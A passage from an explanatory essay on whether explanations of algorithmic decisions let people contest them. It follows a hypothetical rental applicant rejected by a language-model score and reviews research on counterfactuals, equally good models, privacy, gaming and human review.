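People felt better informed the more explanation they saw, but the study didn't test whether they could spot a wrong refusal. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may rely too much on a system if their trust in it rises whether or not the system is trustworthy.

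Information can reassure people without answering their question. Many participants felt better after learning that gender ranked last among the 11 factors. But the ranking described the model's decisions on average, and a factor that rarely matters can still decide one person's case. One participant noticed that the length of the loan ranked low, even though changing it would have got the applicant approved.

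Even with the most information, about 14% still wanted to know why the lender used these factors or ranked them as it did. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2026) argues that people need this kind of rationale, as well as an account of the system, to contest a decision. For Pereira, that would mean learning why the company thinks people with address gaps miss more rent payments.

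In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, including job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers. Each participant heard about either an algorithm that predicts a job-seeker's chances of finding work or a health wristband for older people, asked a researcher their own questions about it, and then decided whether it should be put into use. After hearing the answers, nine were more confident in their decision, while six felt they understood the system less well than before. Several sensed that they were missing something but couldn't say what.

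They asked how the systems worked, but also why anyone wanted to introduce them, how to correct a mistake, and whether there was a right of appeal. One counsellor asked what the factor "regional labour market" meant and, on learning that it also stood in for where a person lived, called it "quite discriminatory". A list of factors would have included the name without revealing the problem, which came out only because the counsellor could ask what the name meant.

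People like explanations written by language models, but this doesn't show that the explanations help them find errors. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of spotting fake reviews, participants rated such explanations above highlighted words on all six measures, including satisfaction, trust and persuasiveness. In the LSAT experiment described in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people gave the language model's explanations the highest ratings for clarity and trust but still missed more than half of the system's mistakes.

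### The argument from self-advocacy

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people have a right to explanation because they need one to look after their own interests. In outline, her argument runs as follows:

1. People have a strong interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to pursue and defend their interests when institutions make decisions about them.
2. Self-advocacy includes planning for future decisions and contesting past ones.
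3. People can't do either properly without knowing how an institution decides and why it reached its decision about them.
4. An interest this important gives people a right to what it requires, unless the cost to others is too high.
5. People therefore have a right to explanation.

One of her examples is Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for low-skilled service jobs. The employers' software rejected him partly because of his answers to a personality test. His complaint of discrimination depended on the test having affected the decision, and he could hardly have complained without knowing that it had.

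Huang and Grote (2026) review the main objections in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. Some critics see a double standard, because the argument seems to require more openness from algorithms than companies and public bodies normally provide about human decisions. There is some evidence that the reasons people give for their decisions are incomplete too. *Judge AI* (2026) looks back at an experiment in which 31 judges ruled on an appeal and explained their rulings. Sympathy for the defendant appears to have influenced the judges, but none of them mentioned it, and three gave reasons that supported the opposite ruling.

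However, a defendant who disagrees with a judge has more than the judge's stated reasons, because a higher court can examine the record and reverse the ruling. The same standard would give Pereira more than a letter. Many people seem to expect this. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analyses public responses to a discussion paper on AI. Most respondents thought that the processes for challenging an AI system's decision should be the same as those for challenging a person's, with an emphasis on human review.

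Other critics doubt that explanations make self-advocacy possible. Understanding an algorithmic explanation can take statistical training and knowledge of the field, which most applicants lack. Some of them want independent institutions to check that models are safe, as regulators check medicines. Huang and Grote object that this takes away the individual's role. Such checks would also miss many individual errors, because a model can pass every general test and still reject Pereira over a wrong date in her file.

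Another objection is that self-advocacy may be too narrow a basis for a right, so the argument needs support from some other value. This objection matters more to philosophers than to Pereira, who would get the same letter either way.

### Why a reason may not reveal a mistake

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that standard explanations give people too little to overturn a decision. They distinguish what a company decided from what it should have decided by its own standards. Let x be the true facts in Pereira's application, p(x) the real probability that someone with those facts pays the rent on time, and τ the lowest probability the company will accept. Then:

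correct decision on these facts: accept if p(x) > τ

actual decision: accept if p̂(x̃) > τ

Here x̃ is the information the company has recorded and p̂ is its model's estimate. The decision can be wrong because either the record or the estimate is wrong. Even a decision that is correct on these facts can be wrong about Pereira, who might have paid every month.

People usually look for mistakes by comparing an explanation with common sense. They expect similar applicants to get the same decision, and a higher income not to hurt an application. Suppose the company told Pereira that it would have accepted her if her gap had been three months instead of four. If one month makes no real difference to the risk, the two decisions can't both be right. But the mistake might be accepting her with a three-month gap, in which case the company was right to reject her.

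Freiesleben and colleagues prove versions of this result for three common types of explanation. Even when common sense is right, an explanation that conflicts with it shows only that the model makes an error somewhere among similar cases. Since most models make errors somewhere, the company could admit this and still refuse to change its decision.

The result applies only when people judge explanations against rules of thumb about how a model should behave. It doesn't cover an explanation that reveals a false fact or an illegal reason. Freiesleben and colleagues also set aside ethical objections to the company's standards. If Pereira thinks no landlord should penalise people for having been homeless, she is objecting to the company's policy, and better evidence about how the model applied it won't settle her objection.

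### Four kinds of evidence for Pereira

Freiesleben and colleagues want companies to tell people whether equally good models would have decided differently and what information the company used about them. They also want people to be able to run a limited number of altered applications and submit information the company hadn't considered.

Suppose the company had ten equally good models, of which six would reject Pereira and four would accept her. Whichever decision is correct, at least four of the models are wrong about her. In general:

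probability that a randomly chosen model is wrong about her ≥ the smaller of (share that accept, share that reject)

The six-to-four split shows that her result depended on which model the company chose, when it had no good reason to prefer one over another. That is a fair argument for asking a person to look at the application again. It doesn't mean that her rejection has at least a 40% chance of being wrong, because if rejection is the correct decision, all six models that rejected her are right. If all ten models had rejected her, they could still have shared the same mistake.

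This evidence would be hard to get for a language model. Freiesleben and colleagues have in mind a company that trains its own model and could train others on the same data, but the property company rents its model. It could give her application to several language models, but a disagreement might only mean that some of them were worse at predicting missed rent. To rule that out, the company would have to know that the models were equally good, and it has no payment records for the people it rejected.

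The record of what the company used is probably more valuable to Pereira. Suppose she sees it and finds that she typed the wrong month for one of her moves, which created the gap. With the month corrected, she scores 66. If she can prove the date, the company will struggle to defend the rejection, because its own model now gives her a passing score. With a language model, the record should include the whole prompt, since the company's instructions or past cases retrieved by its software may also have affected the score.

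Two test queries, one with a higher income and one without the gap, would have shown her that the letter left out the decisive factor. They wouldn't have proved the rejection wrong, but she would have known to check her dates.

The usefulness of each kind of evidence depends on how the decision was made. Asking about equally good models would not help the family in Arunkumar's public housing case, because written rules determine the result. A test query with lower assets would show that the family's home was a second obstacle. New information, such as proof that the family had put the home up for sale, could then remove that obstacle.

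Pereira could also add facts that the application form had no place for. Suppose the gap was real because she spent those months in a friend's spare room, and her bank statements show that she paid the friend every month. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the best possible decisions based on more information are, on average, wrong no more often than the best possible decisions based on less. The result assumes that the company weighs the new information correctly. Applicants will mostly send what helps them, so the company has to allow for what they leave out.

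A language model can read an unexpected letter and produce a new score, which a conventional scoring program can't do. But the letter's wording might affect the score as much as the payments do, so an employee should check the bank statements.

### Cost, privacy and gaming

Freiesleben and colleagues accept that all this could be expensive. A company might have to train several models, protect its trade secrets and answer everyone who sends in new documents. They reply that the right to contest a decision means little without such evidence, and that a company unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. For the property company, a few extra runs would cost very little, and most of the expense would be staff time spent reading documents.

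Concentrating on close cases could limit that burden. In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues studied how people contest decisions about land and housing in rural India and affordable housing in American cities. They suggest that an algorithm could ask an applicant for more information when the case is close to the cut-off. This might prevent some wrong refusals before anyone has to appeal. It wouldn't help Pereira, though, because her score was 12 points below the cut-off. An error can move a score so far that the case no longer looks close.

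Huang and Grote note that someone who runs enough test queries may be able to reconstruct a model or infer private information about other people, so companies would have to limit the number. A few queries about one application are unlikely to expose a large language model. Showing her the prompt may be a bigger privacy risk for the property company if its software had added details of earlier applicants. The company would need to remove anything that identified them.

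An applicant might also use the queries to find out which false income would get them the flat. The company can reduce this risk by asking for proof before it changes the decision, just as Pereira would have to prove her dates. Huang and Grote raise the harder problem that people who are already well off tend to be better able to work out what a system rewards and adapt to it, so more information could widen inequalities.

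### What counterfactual explanations can support

Huang and Grote apply a lower standard than Freiesleben and colleagues. They ask whether a counterfactual explanation gives someone enough evidence of a possible serious error to trigger a review, even if it isn't enough to overturn the decision. The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because an error among similar cases might justify a review.

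Counterfactuals are most useful for challenging discrimination. A statement that a company would have interviewed a candidate had he been white, with everything else the same, may be enough on its own to demand a review. Other counterfactuals need supporting evidence. Behm, who had good reports from earlier employers, would have had to show that his illness explained his test result and was irrelevant to the job.

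The right statement is hard to get, because letters that advise people on how to reapply mention things they can change, such as income, but complaints of discrimination usually concern things they can't, such as race or age. Checking each characteristic separately may not be enough. A company might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were a white woman or a Black man, but accept her if she were a white man. Each added characteristic roughly doubles the number of combinations to test, as with the factors in Pereira's application.

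Some discrimination is indirect, for example when a model uses an address that closely tracks race. In Pereira's invented results, moving her previous address to another district barely changed the score. That doesn't support a complaint about the district, but a test with only one other district can't rule out indirect discrimination.

A counterfactual can also help someone argue that a general pattern doesn't apply to them. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan who is likely to develop chronic fatigue according to a hospital's model. The model would have given a lower risk if he ate meat, since vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual shows him the pattern behind the prediction, but he needs medical knowledge to see why it doesn't fit him. Pereira would need less expertise to explain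 that she had paid for a friend's spare room.

Counterfactuals are a poor tool for finding mistakes in the data. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. She would discover the error if the explanation happened to give a debt-to-income limit that she already met, but an explanation about the size of her deposit would not reveal it. It is simpler and more reliable for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

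Huang and Grote propose letting people choose their own counterfactuals, with a limit on the number and a case worker to help. This would make it harder for a company to mislead people by choosing the explanation that suits it. People may not know which facts about themselves matter, so the case worker would ask, much as a doctor asks about a patient's habits. Behm knew he had bipolar disorder but might not have connected it with a personality test.

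Other researchers have reached similar ideas by working with the people involved. *Humans in the contestability loop designing for social counselors* (2026) describes an interface, designed with social counsellors, for understanding and contesting the results of a welfare fraud detection system. Karusala and colleagues recommend more money for people who help applicants, and suggest that systems ask applicants whether they want to be put in touch with one of these helpers instead of just listing a phone number. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), a study of a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals, also includes procedures as well as information among the needs of people subject to decisions.

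### Replace the model, check its arguments or review the decision

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use models that people can understand directly. She reasoned that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. She also argued that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data is organised into meaningful factors. Schoeffer and colleagues similarly suggest simple models as a possible remedy, because their participants wanted to know whether each factor helped or hurt, and with a complex model there may be no general answer.

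Rudin's argument fits Pereira's case quite well. Without a language model, the company could put her income, time in the job and address history into a scorecard and tell her exactly how many points she lost because of the gap.

The approach is harder to apply when the evidence is written in ordinary language, like a landlord's reference, because a scorecard can't process free text. A company could have a language model answer fixed questions about the letter, such as whether the landlord reports any late payments, and then use a scorecard to calculate the result from the answers. The model's reading of the letter would remain opaque, but Pereira could check each answer against the letter. This would work less well for an essay or a medical history, where much of what matters may not fit a list of questions.

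Even a perfectly transparent scorecard can contain a wrong date or penalise something irrelevant. Pereira would find the problem sooner, but she would still need somebody to correct it.

Herrewijnen and colleagues would keep the language model but have people treat its explanations as arguments to check. Researchers would judge those arguments by whether they help people make better decisions and take effective action. In their medical example, the model presents evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, and the doctor decides. The property company could likewise ask the model for arguments for and against Pereira, without a score, and have the leasing agent decide.

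This would suit the agent, who can check each argument against the file, but it would suit Pereira less well if the model has already made the decision. She might refute the argument about her income and still be rejected because of the gap. Herrewijnen and colleagues partly recognise this, since they require an explanation to be faithful before anyone acts on it. They also accept that explanations alone aren't enough when a system makes high-stakes decisions without human involvement.

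The remaining option is to keep the explanation and add a human reviewer with access to the evidence. This addresses Pereira's problem most directly, because the reviewer can correct a false date, consider her bank statements and question whether the gap should count at all. Human review can also be combined with a scorecard or with a model that only supplies arguments.

A review can fail if the reviewer trusts the score. The caseworkers who received wrong suggestions from a chatbot did worse than those who received none. An employee who starts with a score of 48 and a convincing paragraph could make the same mistake. The reviewer should read Pereira's application and her new evidence before seeing the score or the paragraph, and must have the authority to accept her even if her score is below 60.
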